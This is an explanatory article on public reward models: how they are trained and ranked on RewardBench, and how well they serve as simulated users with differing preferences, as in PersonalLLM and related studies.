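# Public reward models as stand-ins for users with different preferences

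## What reward models are and how public ones are ranked

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for a better answer. It learns to do this from comparisons of answers. Any rule that scores answers this way, learned or not, is called a reward function. Developers use reward models in place of human judges because a person needs minutes to compare two long answers, while a reward model can score millions during the training of another AI system. Many laboratories publish the weights of their reward models so that anyone can download and run them. Since 2024, leaderboards have ranked these public models by how often they give the better answer the higher score.

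People want different things from the same assistant. For example, one person may want a two-line reply to a medical question, while another wants a long one with every caveat. Researchers who test methods for serving such heterogeneous preferences need many users with known, differing tastes, who are expensive to recruit. Some researchers have therefore treated each of several public reward models as if it were one person. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how a reward model arrives at its scores and partly on what a high leaderboard rank measures.

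### How comparisons become a score

The raw material is a large set of choices. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. To turn choices into numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

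P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Because the chance depends only on the difference between rewards, adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 4 from one model can't be compared with a reward of 4 from another.

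The network usually starts life as a language model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the common recipe: give a copy of the language model a final layer that outputs a single number, then adjust the weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the rater made:

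loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the network currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4 in a pair, the lead of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a rater picks A. If the rater picked A, the loss is 0.37 (it would be 0.13 with a lead of 2.0), and training pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores the other way, about twice as strongly. Training repeats this over tens of thousands to tens of millions of pairs.

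### How the score steers a language model

The language model that developers want to improve is called the policy. The simplest way to steer it is best-of-n, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.3, 1.9, −0.6 and 1.1, the user gets the one that scored 1.9.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, because without it the policy tends to find bad answers that score well. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers,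 without the scoring loop. A reward model can choose the preferred answer in each pair.

Whatever the method, nothing about the raters reaches the policy except through the reward.

### What pooling does to disagreement

The loss above has no term for who made the choice. Suppose many raters compare A with B, and a share q of them choose A. If the model gives A probability p, its average loss on the pair is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. The fitted probability is therefore an average of the raters' choices.

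If 60 of 100 raters would choose A over B 95% of the time and the other 40 would choose A 5% of the time, they choose A 59% of the time on average. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that into a lead of 0.36 for A, although each rater's own choices give a lead of 2.9 to either A or B. The pooled model therefore describes a mild preference that none of the raters has. The fit would be the same if every rater chose A 59% of the time. Best-of-n ignores the size of the lead and gives everyone A, the higher-scoring response, including the 40 who would nearly always choose B.

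Real reward models only approximate this, because most training pairs have only one vote and the network has to generalise from similar pairs, but the effect is in the same direction.

An average preference describes individual raters well on a consensus pair, where nearly everyone prefers the same answer, such as a correct sum over an incorrect one. On a contested pair, where reasonable people disagree, the average may not describe anyone. Averaging also limits accuracy. If raters split 60 to 40, no reward function that ignores who is asking can match more than 60% of their votes on that pair. Lambert and colleagues note that the older human-preference test sets have such ceilings, between 60% and 70%, because annotators disagree.

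### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are built

That ceiling is one reason the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built a different kind of test, RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They looked for pairs with a checkable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a false fact in the other. In much of the code portion, the two answers differ by one or two tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Other pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, or a refusal of a dangerous request with compliance. A reward model wins a pair if it scores the chosen answer higher. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it wins, and guessing earns 50%.

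The final score is a weighted average of five sections. Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning count fully, while Prior Sets, which consists of the older human-preference data, counts half. ArmoRM, a public model with 8 billion parameters, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on Prior Sets, for a final score of 89.0. Prior Sets has the most contested pairs but makes up only a ninth of the total. Lambert and colleagues' reasons for the lower weight include noise and a lack of clearly defined tasks.

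*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In most domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The six domains use different methods to decide which answer is right. The last column gives the scores of the leading public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the Chinese company Skywork AI.

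| Domain | Prompts | What settles the right answer | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models, judging separately, concur | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote over many sampled solutions, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Written rules on when to refuse, then a manual check | 96.7 |
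| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | The makers wrote questions with several right answers | 81.2 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, which is 84.1 for this model. Because the domains differ in size, one Ties question affects the overall score almost five times as much as one Focus question.

Most of these items are consensus pairs by design. Malik and colleagues chose accuracy over human votes because votes bring subjective preferences into the target. They based the Safety domain on an existing scheme for when a model should decline a request, but dropped its contested categories, including subjective matters and requests that treat the model as human. Some contested material remains. One Safety item is a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer marked correct is a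 refusal, which many hobbyists would rate poorly.

The Ties domain is the most relevant to simulated users. A typical question asks for a color of the rainbow, and "red" and "green" are equally right. To get full marks, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "green" far above "red" can therefore lose points. This penalty is sensible for a general-purpose judge, but users differ in which acceptable answers they strongly prefer.

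### What the ranking predicts

A benchmark score is meant to predict how good a policy will become under a given reward model, so that developers don't have to run an expensive experiment to find out. The scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had a policy write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best answer. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

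RewardBench 2 scores are much less useful for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning. The same team ran PPO with 17 reward models it had trained itself, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models came from the same base model as the policy, and all of them raised its average to around 60, though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69. Three others, built on a different base model, scored higher on RewardBench 2, from 69 to 73, but left the policy between 54.5 and 56.4, so picking the top-ranked reward model would have produced a worse policy.

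Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem using human votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, they used nine public reward models to label training data for nine copies of the same policy, then put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with how well the copies did. Accuracy on a separate set of human votes was a better predictor. That set is part of a benchmark named PPE and contains 16,038 choices by 6,120 people. The best reward model at the time matched about 67% of those choices. The experiment was small, with nine reward models and one training method, and RewardBench may predict better under other conditions. Still, both studies measure success by right answers or by the votes of a crowd, and a reward model could do well on either measure without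 matching any particular person's preferences.

The benchmarks seem to rank reward models similarly. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 among RewardBench, RewardBench 2, the two halves of PPE and RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell substance from style. These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement, because the team deliberately trained three of the models on reversed preferences, and any test will put such models last. Without those three, the correlation recomputed from the published scores is still about 0.90 between the two RewardBenches, but it drops from 0.89 to about 0.46 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. The remaining 14 models all score between 59.5% and 63.5% on the human votes, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation. Even so, the strong agreement is between tests made of consensus pairs,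 and two models that rank close together on these tests may still prefer different answers.

### The current standings

The original RewardBench no longer separates good models from each other. Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement of March 2024 ranked Starling-RM-34B first, with a score of 81.4 in the accompanying paper. By mid-2025 several models scored about 95, and Skywork's newest reached 96.4. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer tests did not consistently improve. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

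Some of the rise came from training data that overlapped with the benchmark. Skywork removed 4,957 training pairs from an earlier dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts (*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026)). Ai2 has since frozen the old leaderboard and warned that many of its top models had trained on contaminated data.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which collects the item-by-item results of 188 models, lists the benchmark as unsaturated, meaning that the best models can still improve on it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has led the trained reward models since 2025. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the Skywork model's score of 84.1 from the official leaderboard in May 2026, ahead of 82.1 for LMUnit, a much larger model from Contextual AI. In June, the Skywork model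 was still the best trained reward model in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026).

Two systems have higher published scores. Liu and colleagues report 86.5 for an experimental version of the Skywork model with more training data. Weng and colleagues reach 85.1 without training a reward model. They have a general-purpose language model grade answers against criteria written in advance for each prompt. The general-purpose judges in their comparison date from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5, so the comparison does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would score.

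### Several models as several users

Anyone can now download a dozen reward models that score well on RewardBench 2, but their rank does little to show whether they can stand in for a dozen different users, because it rests mostly on pairs of responses that users would judge the same way. The models are also not independent of one another, since seven of the 21 entries in Malik and colleagues' table of top performers come from Skywork AI.

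Whether reward models can stand in for users also depends on the purpose. A researcher testing a personalisation method, which adapts answers to a person based on their earlier choices, needs simulated users. These are reward functions that play the part of people, as in the PersonalLLM benchmark. They do not have to match any real person's taste, but they do have to differ from one another about as much as people do, and over similar things. Otherwise, a method that beats its rivals on simulated users may lose to them on real ones.

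A deployed system needs reward models that match its actual users. Suppose a company matches each customer to the public reward model that best fits that customer's past choices, and uses that model to steer its assistant. Wherever the model differs from the customer, the customer gets a worse answer. These differences are probably large. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models against individual preferences, no model scored above 76% in any domain. A dozen models that differ in realistic ways but resemble none of the company's customers would be good enough for the researcher but useless to the company.

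## Using public reward models as simulated users

Rame, Couairon and colleagues made an early attempt to serve diverse preferences with several downloaded reward models in *Rewarded soups* (2023). They trained one copy of a language model on each reward model, then averaged the copies' weights. For a user who cares 70% about the first reward and 30% about the second, they use a weighted average, with 70% on the first copy and 30% on the second. This takes far less compute than a separate training run for every possible user.

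Two reward models from the Hugging Face library stood in for users with different preferences about summaries of news stories and Reddit posts. One, built on GPT-2, rewards completeness, and the other, built on BART, checks whether a summary is faithful to its source. Two copies of a language model, each trained with one of these reward models, wrote different summaries. Given a story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires, the completeness copy mentioned that the UN and the US embassy had declared no-go zones, while the faithfulness copy wrote only that vigilante violence had caused panic and death.

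For technical questions, film reviews and general assistance, the team mostly used reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The team claims only that these models all assess whether an answer is adequate and that they differ in architecture and training procedure. Nothing links those differences to differences between people.

A user in this work is a weighted mix of the reward models, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that such mixes can't represent every human preference. Testing with similar reward models can also overstate how well their method works. In their image experiments, averaging the copies did better than training directly on the mixed reward when the two rewards were similar measures of beauty, but worse when they added a detector of unsafe images, whose scores conflicted with image quality.

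### How PersonalLLM builds a user

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University extended this idea to a whole population of users in their benchmark, *PersonalLLM*. They wanted pairs of answers that people would disagree about, and simulated users who disagree about them.

The prompts came from a pool of 37,919 in existing datasets. After those longer than 2,400 characters were removed, 10,402 were drawn at random. About 78% of these come from Anthropic's collection of requests for help, 12% from Nvidia's HelpSteer and the rest from RewardBench. Eight language models that were strong in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each answered every prompt once. Strong models were chosen in the hope that their answers would differ in taste and not in quality. Of the 10,402 prompts, 1,000 were set aside for testing.

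Some of the prompts leave little room for taste, although the team describes them all as open-ended. One asks for five words that rhyme with "cat". The eight answers differ mainly in the choice of words, the formatting and whether there is an introductory sentence. A reward model still gives each list a different score, so a simulated user has a favourite even where a real person would have no preference.

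The team then scored every answer with ten public reward models, chosen for their strong performance on RewardBench. Three come from OpenAssistant and three from a single Hugging Face account, and most have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. One of the ten, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, is an odd choice because it is a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Zollo and colleagues don't mention reversing the sign of its scores. If they didn't reverse it, a simulated user who relies on this model tends to prefer the more harmful of two answers.

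A user is a list of ten weights. The reward that user i assigns to answer y to prompt x is the weighted sum of the ten scores:

Rᵢ(x, y) = w₁·RM₁(x, y) + w₂·RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀·RM₁₀(x, y)

Because the ten scores for every answer are already stored, simulating a new user takes almost no computation. The researcher draws ten weights and does some arithmetic, without running a neural network.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It has a concentration parameter, α, which sets how evenly a typical list is spread. When α is very large, every weight is close to 0.1, so all users are nearly the same average user. When α is close to 0, nearly all the weight falls on one randomly chosen model, and the population becomes ten blocs of near-identical users. The team tried α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The Dirichlet formula gives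 the following shares for ten models:

| α | Users with over half their weight on one model | Users with over 90% on one model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 14% |

The main experiments use α = 0.05. In a sample of a thousand users drawn this way, each of the ten models has a heavy weight for around 90 users, so most users are variations on ten sets of preferences.

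Suppose there are only three reward models and three answers to a question about what to do in Italy. Answer A recommends food, B recommends architecture, and C recommends shopping. The table gives the models' scores, followed by the rewards different users assign.

| | A | B | C | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | A |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | B |
| Model 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | C |
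| Ann, with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | A |
| Ben, with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | B |
| Cat, with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | C |
| Dan, with equal weights | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.00 | B |

Ann's reward for A, for example, is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 1.5. With a low α, most users resemble Ann, Ben or Cat, and the population splits about evenly among the three answers. With a high α, most resemble Dan and choose B, which no model ranks last.

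### When the scores are on different scales

The weighted sum makes sense only if a point from one model means about as much as a point from another. Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee this. The loss on a correctly ordered pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so a model trained for longer, or on cleaner data, can end up with much larger gaps.

Zollo and colleagues do not describe putting the ten models' scores on a common scale, and the formula uses each score as it is. Adding a constant to one model's scores is still harmless, but a difference in spread between the models' scores is not.

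Suppose Model 3's scores in the example were multiplied by ten, to 0, 10 and 20. C still has its highest score, but Ann's rewards for the three answers are now 1.5, 2.0 and 2.2, so she chooses C as well, even though she gives Model 3 only a tenth of her weight. Ben and Dan also switch to C, so four users with different weights now have the same favourite.

A model's influence on a user is therefore roughly its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. If the spreads of the ten models differ a lot, α no longer controls how diverse the population is, and the models with the widest spreads will determine more users' preferences than their weights suggest. The problem is smallest at α = 0.01, where most users have almost all their weight on one model, and it grows as users become more mixed. The team found that preferences become more uniform as α rises. Ordinary averaging would produce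 that pattern, but so would one or two models with wide spreads.

A simple remedy is to divide each model's scores by their typical spread across the answers to a prompt before weighting them. Anyone using the published scores can still do this.

### What no mixture can express

If all ten reward models score answer y above answer y′, then every simulated user prefers y, whatever the weights, even after rescaling.

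The proof is short. Write d₁, …, d₁₀ for the leads that the ten models give to y, so that d₁ = RM₁(x, y) − RM₁(x, y′), and so on. Subtracting user i's reward for y′ from the reward for y gives:

Rᵢ(x, y) − Rᵢ(x, y′) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₀d₁₀

Every lead is positive by assumption and no weight is negative, so no term is negative. The weights sum to 1, so at least one weight is positive, and its term is positive too. The total is therefore positive, and the user prefers y.

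This argument holds for any α and any number of users. When all ten models prefer one answer to another, even a million draws from the Dirichlet distribution won't produce a user who disagrees. So if all ten models score one of the eight answers below the same other answer, it can't be any user's favourite. The same limit applies to the users in *Rewarded soups*, which are mixes of the same type.

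Researchers want the models to agree on consensus pairs, but agreement is a problem when it reflects tastes the models share because they learned from similar data. If all ten prefer a friendly opening line to a curt reply, the simulated population has no one who likes curt replies, though plenty of real people do. A personalisation method could fail all those people and still get a perfect score on the benchmark.

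One reward model that favors a view is enough to bring it back, even if the others don't, because a simulated user with all their weight on that model will hold it. If α is low and the models' scores are on similar scales, about a tenth of the simulated users will hold that view. The share of simulated users who hold a view therefore depends mainly on how many of the ten models favor it, which has no particular connection with how many people hold it.

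Negative weights would remove the limit, but a user with negative weights can prefer answers that the whole panel scores low, including false and harmful ones. A researcher would need some other way to tell unusual tastes from a preference for bad answers.

### How varied the simulated users are

To check whether their simulated users disagree, Zollo and colleagues had 1,000 of them choose their favourite of the eight answers to each test prompt. One answer won a majority of the votes on only about half of the prompts. At least five of the eight answers received votes on roughly 60% of the prompts.

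For comparison, the team tried persona prompting, in which a model judges answers as a described person would. With 1,000 descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection, one answer won a majority of votes on close to 90% of prompts, and five or more answers received at least one vote on only about 30%. The team concludes that its own users are considerably more diverse.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the model that received the personas was itself one of the ten reward models, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Reward models aren't trained to adopt a persona, such as a retired farmer, and score answers as that person would. The personas may have barely affected its scores, in which case the near-unanimous votes are just one model's judgment repeated 1,000 times. A fairer test would give the personas to a strong chat model, which is trained to follow such instructions. The team avoided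 GPT-4 as a judge because of its cost and because its behaviour can change without notice. Those are reasonable grounds for a benchmark, but it remains an open question how diverse the preferences produced by persona prompting can be.

More diversity is also not always better. If 1,000 users chose among eight answers at random, no answer would come near a majority and every answer would get votes on every prompt. These random users would look more diverse than PersonalLLM's simulated users on both measures. We would need real people's votes on the same eight answers to know how much diversity is right, and PersonalLLM did not collect them.

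Reaching a majority on half of the prompts is a lot of agreement for a panel of ten. If ten reward models each picked one of eight answers at random, six or more would pick the same one on about one prompt in 250. Either the models share many preferences or a few of them dominate the weighted sums.

There is better evidence that the simulated users disagree where disagreement makes sense. Their votes were more spread out on prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts that began with "who", "when" or "where". Random votes would not produce this pattern, although the persona-prompted reward model also did. The team also fitted a separate statistical model to each user's choices to see which features predicted a winning answer. The users did not all favour long answers or bulleted lists, which is reassuring because both are well-known biases of reward models. They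 did tend to like educational answers and dislike very formal ones, though to different degrees. These may be some of the shared preferences that the mixtures can't avoid.

### The OpinionQA test

Only one of the team's tests compares the simulated users with real people. It uses OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. One question is how worried people are about computer programs making hiring decisions, with four options from "very worried" to "not at all worried". Each simulated user treats the options as answers to a prompt and chooses the one with the highest reward. The team can then compare the share of simulated users who choose each option with the share of Americans who did.

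The score for a question is 1 − W, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of shares. W is the least movement needed to turn one set into the other, counting both how many people move and how far they move along the scale. If W is scaled to a maximum of 1, a perfect match scores 1 and the worst mismatch scores 0.

The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US population. Zollo and colleagues report that this is higher than the score of any language model in the original OpinionQA study, and close to the scores of some large groups of real Americans. The simulated users also scored higher than the language models on 59 of 60 demographic groups.

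The exception is people who did not finish high school, for whom the simulated users scored 0.832 and ada scored 0.835. Ada, a weak model and the smallest in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, also did well on the other groups, scoring 0.817 for white Americans against the simulated users' 0.832. Text-davinci-003, a far more capable OpenAI model, scored only about 0.70 for each of these two groups. Since ada easily beats text-davinci-003 on this test, the test is probably measuring something other than knowledge of public opinion.

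A likely explanation is that the test favors answers spread across the options. Suppose 20% of Americans choose the first of four options, 35% the second, 30% the third and 15% the fourth. A population that answers at random gives each option 25% and scores 0.93, while one that knows the most popular answer and always gives it scores only 0.73. Random answers do worse when opinion is lopsided. If the human shares are 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, random answers score 0.70 and always giving the most popular answer scores 0.80. But survey writers have reason to ask questions that divide the public, and random answers score well on those.

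The same arithmetic shows that a score of 0.839 is easy to reach. On a yes-or-no question that splits Americans 66 to 34, a population that divides evenly scores 0.84. A panel of ten models, each answering for a tenth of the users by coin flip, scores 0.81 on average. The team compared its users with language models but not with a population that answers at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.839 reflects a resemblance to Americans.

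The scores for separate groups support the same conclusion. The single simulated population scores between 0.803 and 0.841 against all 60 groups, including groups that often disagree with one another. A set of answers near the middle of the groups' answers would also score about equally against all of them.

The test compares shares one question at a time, so even a perfect score would not show whether each simulated user's answers fit together as a real person's do. Personalisation depends most on that consistency. For example, the test does not check whether simulated users who worry about hiring software also tend to worry about other technology, as real people do. Shuffling the answers among the simulated users, separately for each question, would not change the score, but no user would have a coherent outlook left to learn.

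### What the benchmark is for

Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users are a "high-fidelity depiction of human behavior". They list the users' realism as a limitation and note that they have not exhaustively tested the users for bias or for resemblance to any particular group. They defend the approach by analogy with ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. Distinguishing 120 dog breeds is not a realistic task for most vision systems, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better in real applications.

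It is reasonable to hope that the analogy with ImageNet holds, but that requires the methods that perform best on simulated users to perform best on real ones too. Researchers learned that the best methods on ImageNet also worked well elsewhere by trying them. The PersonalLLM paper includes no such test with people.

The paper's experiments show where simulated and real users might differ. In one, an assistant built on Llama 3 8B had to please 1,000 new users, each with only five past choices on unrelated prompts. The assistant could borrow examples from the 20 users who seemed most similar among 10,000 earlier ones. This worked slightly better than using the new user's own history.

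The task might be even harder with real people. At α = 0.05, a typical new simulated user shares a dominant reward model with around 900 of the 10,000 earlier users, so there are many close matches, and ten weights describe each user completely. A real person may have no close match in the database, and ten numbers may not capture their tastes. But those tastes may be easier to recognise from a few choices than the small differences between two reward models.

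### Reward models as held-out users

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treated each reward model as one user instead of using mixtures. Its method learns from many raters a set of features on which tastes differ, then uses a few of a new person's choices to estimate how much that person cares about each feature. The main experiments used artificial users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. After ten choices by a new user, the method correctly predicted 71% of that user's other choices, compared with 63% for an ordinary reward model that doesn't distinguish between users.

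Those users were convenient but contrived, since the researchers had written the 13 properties themselves. To get closer to a real application, where nobody knows what lies behind people's choices, they used public reward models as users in two experiments. In the first, eight models judged pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. In the second, PersonalLLM's ten reward models compared the first two of the eight answers to each prompt. The experiments are not independent, because five models appear in both.

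Each model's choice was the answer it scored higher. This avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying a model's scores by ten doesn't change which of two answers scores higher.

The procedure was leave-one-out cross-validation. With eight models, seven stand in for the raters whose choices train the system, and the eighth stands in for a new user. The system adapts to 50 of the new user's choices and then predicts the rest. This repeats until every model has served as the new user.

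Before training, Barreto and colleagues removed every pair on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. They did this because each reward model reflects an average over many people, so the models tend to agree considerably. If nearly all the pairs were unanimous, telling users apart would bring no benefit. The filter leaves only pairs that split 5–3 or 4–4 with eight models, and 7–3, 6–4 or 5–5 with ten.

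On these pairs, the new method matched or significantly beat both baselines in most cases. One baseline was an ordinary reward model that scores responses the same way for every user. The other adapted to the new user, but used features learned without distinguishing between raters.

The filter makes the task very hard for the ordinary reward model. Suppose it has learned perfectly what the majority of the seven training models prefer. On a pair that splits 5–3, it is right when the new user is one of the five and wrong when the new user is one of the three, so its average accuracy is 62.5%. On a 4–4 pair, it is always wrong, because the seven training models split 4–3 against whichever model is left out. On the discarded pairs, it would have scored between 75% and 100%. A trained model only approximates the majority view, so its results will be less extreme. But the experiment measures the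 value of adaptation where users are most divided, and gives little evidence of its value across a normal day's requests, many of which are not contested.

In some cases, the new method only matched its rivals. Barreto and colleagues suggest that training each reward model on many people's choices probably smoothed out some of the differences between those people. They conjecture that their method would have a larger advantage with the real users behind the reward models.

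This is partly plausible, because pooling does hide disagreement and there would be far more real users. The team's own mathematical analysis shows that with a fixed number of raters, some error can remain however many choices each rater makes, and seven or nine raters are very few for learning how tastes vary.

But people are also less consistent than reward models, which normally make the same choice when given the same two answers twice. A person may waver or misread, so 50 of their choices would tell an adaptive method less about their tastes than 50 choices by a reward model would about its preferences. Larger differences between users would increase the method's advantage and noisier choices would reduce it, but an experiment with reward models as users cannot measure which effect is bigger.

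## How much public reward models agree with one another

How much reward models agree depends mostly on which answers they compare, and partly on how agreement is measured. Barreto and colleagues discarded pairs of answers on which nearly all their reward models agreed, because such agreement was so common. Other researchers had ten top-ranked models rank answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. One model ranked "love" near the top, and another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first.

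### Measures of agreement

The agreement rate is the share of answer pairs in which two reward functions score the same answer higher. Two functions that score answers at random agree on about 50% of pairs.

Kendall's tau puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals the share of pairs on which the two functions agree minus the share on which they disagree, counting every possible pair from a list of answers. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, the agreement rate is (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.5 means the functions agree on 75% of pairs.

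Pearson correlation measures how close two models' raw scores come to a straight line when plotted against each other. Adding a constant to one model's scores, or doubling them, doesn't change the correlation, but a few extreme scores can change it a lot.

Suppose two models score six answers to a request for a day's plan in Rome. The first three are good plans for people with different tastes, and the last three are bad answers.

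| Answer | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Food markets | 3 | 1 |
| Museums | 2 | 3 |
| A long walk | 1 | 2 |
| A plan for Paris | −1 | −1 |
| A refusal | −2 | −2 |
| Random characters | −3 | −3 |

The results depend heavily on whether the bad answers are included:

| Answers compared | Agreement rate | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 87% | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| The three good plans | 33% | −0.33 | −0.50 |

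Twelve of the 15 possible pairs include a bad answer, and the models agree on all twelve. If both models gave the random characters −30 instead of −3, the Pearson correlation for all six answers would rise to 0.996, while tau would stay at 0.73.

Pooling answers to many prompts can make two models correlate just because both give low scores to every answer to a difficult question, even though no user chooses between answers to different questions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids this problem by calculating tau separately for each of 50 prompts, with 100 answers to each, and then averaging.

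### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The most detailed comparison of public reward models is in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). It compares nine models from the top 20 of RewardBench in January 2025, plus the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four of the ten were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family.

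The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's has about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. There are too many possible longer answers to test them all, but limiting answers to one token let the researchers find the ones each model scored highest and lowest.

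Two models from the same developer, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, ranked tokens very differently. The Gemma-based model's top tokens were mostly versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model put "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest. The Llama-based model's lowest tokens were mostly fragments of code, but "homosexuals" was second from last. The team suggests that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of safety training data, so models learn to give the words themselves low scores.

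The models' scores also differ widely in spread. Their variance across tokens was about 12 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and below 0.001 for ArmoRM, so the Skywork model's standard deviation is over a hundred times ArmoRM's. In a mixture of their raw scores, the Skywork model would therefore have more influence than ArmoRM even with a tenth of the weight.

All pairs of models had positively correlated rankings, but the strength of the correlation varied considerably. Christian and colleagues tried to predict each correlation from whether the two models shared a base model or a developer, and from how close they were in size and leaderboard rank. Each factor predicted similarity on its own. When the team combined them, closeness in rank was by far the best predictor, and developer and size did not significantly improve the prediction. Sharing a base model still seemed to matter, but its effect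 was not significant at the usual 5% level.

Ten models are too few to separate rank, base model and size cleanly. The three largest models all use Gemma and held three of the top five places, while all six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th. Models close in rank therefore tend to share a base model and be similar in size.

Most tokens are also nonsense as answers to the question, so these correlations largely reflect how the models order fragments that no assistant would say. The same study includes a more useful second comparison, based on EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia, such as "bike lane" and "sliced bread", and choose which they rank higher. The team collected 1.8 million choices by 12,515 visitors, covering about 7,500 items, and had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person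 or concept.

Tau averaged 0.55 between two reward models, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 78% of pairs. Between a model and the human ranking, it averaged only 0.29, or roughly 65% of pairs, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. The top-ranked item was "unconditional love" for five models, the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM, and "sports bra" for GRM-Llama3-8B. People ranked "universe" first and "human sexual activity" 45th, while the models ranked them 320th and 5,913th on average.

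Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models trained for similar purposes are not interchangeable. For simulating users, it matters just as much that the models agree with one another more than with the crowd. Some of that gap may come from the test itself, because the website's visitors are not a representative sample, see pictures, and answer a slightly different question. The human ranking also pools everyone's choices, and the team had no data on individual visitors, so we can't say whether two people would typically agree more or less often than two of these models.

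### Searching for the strongest disagreements

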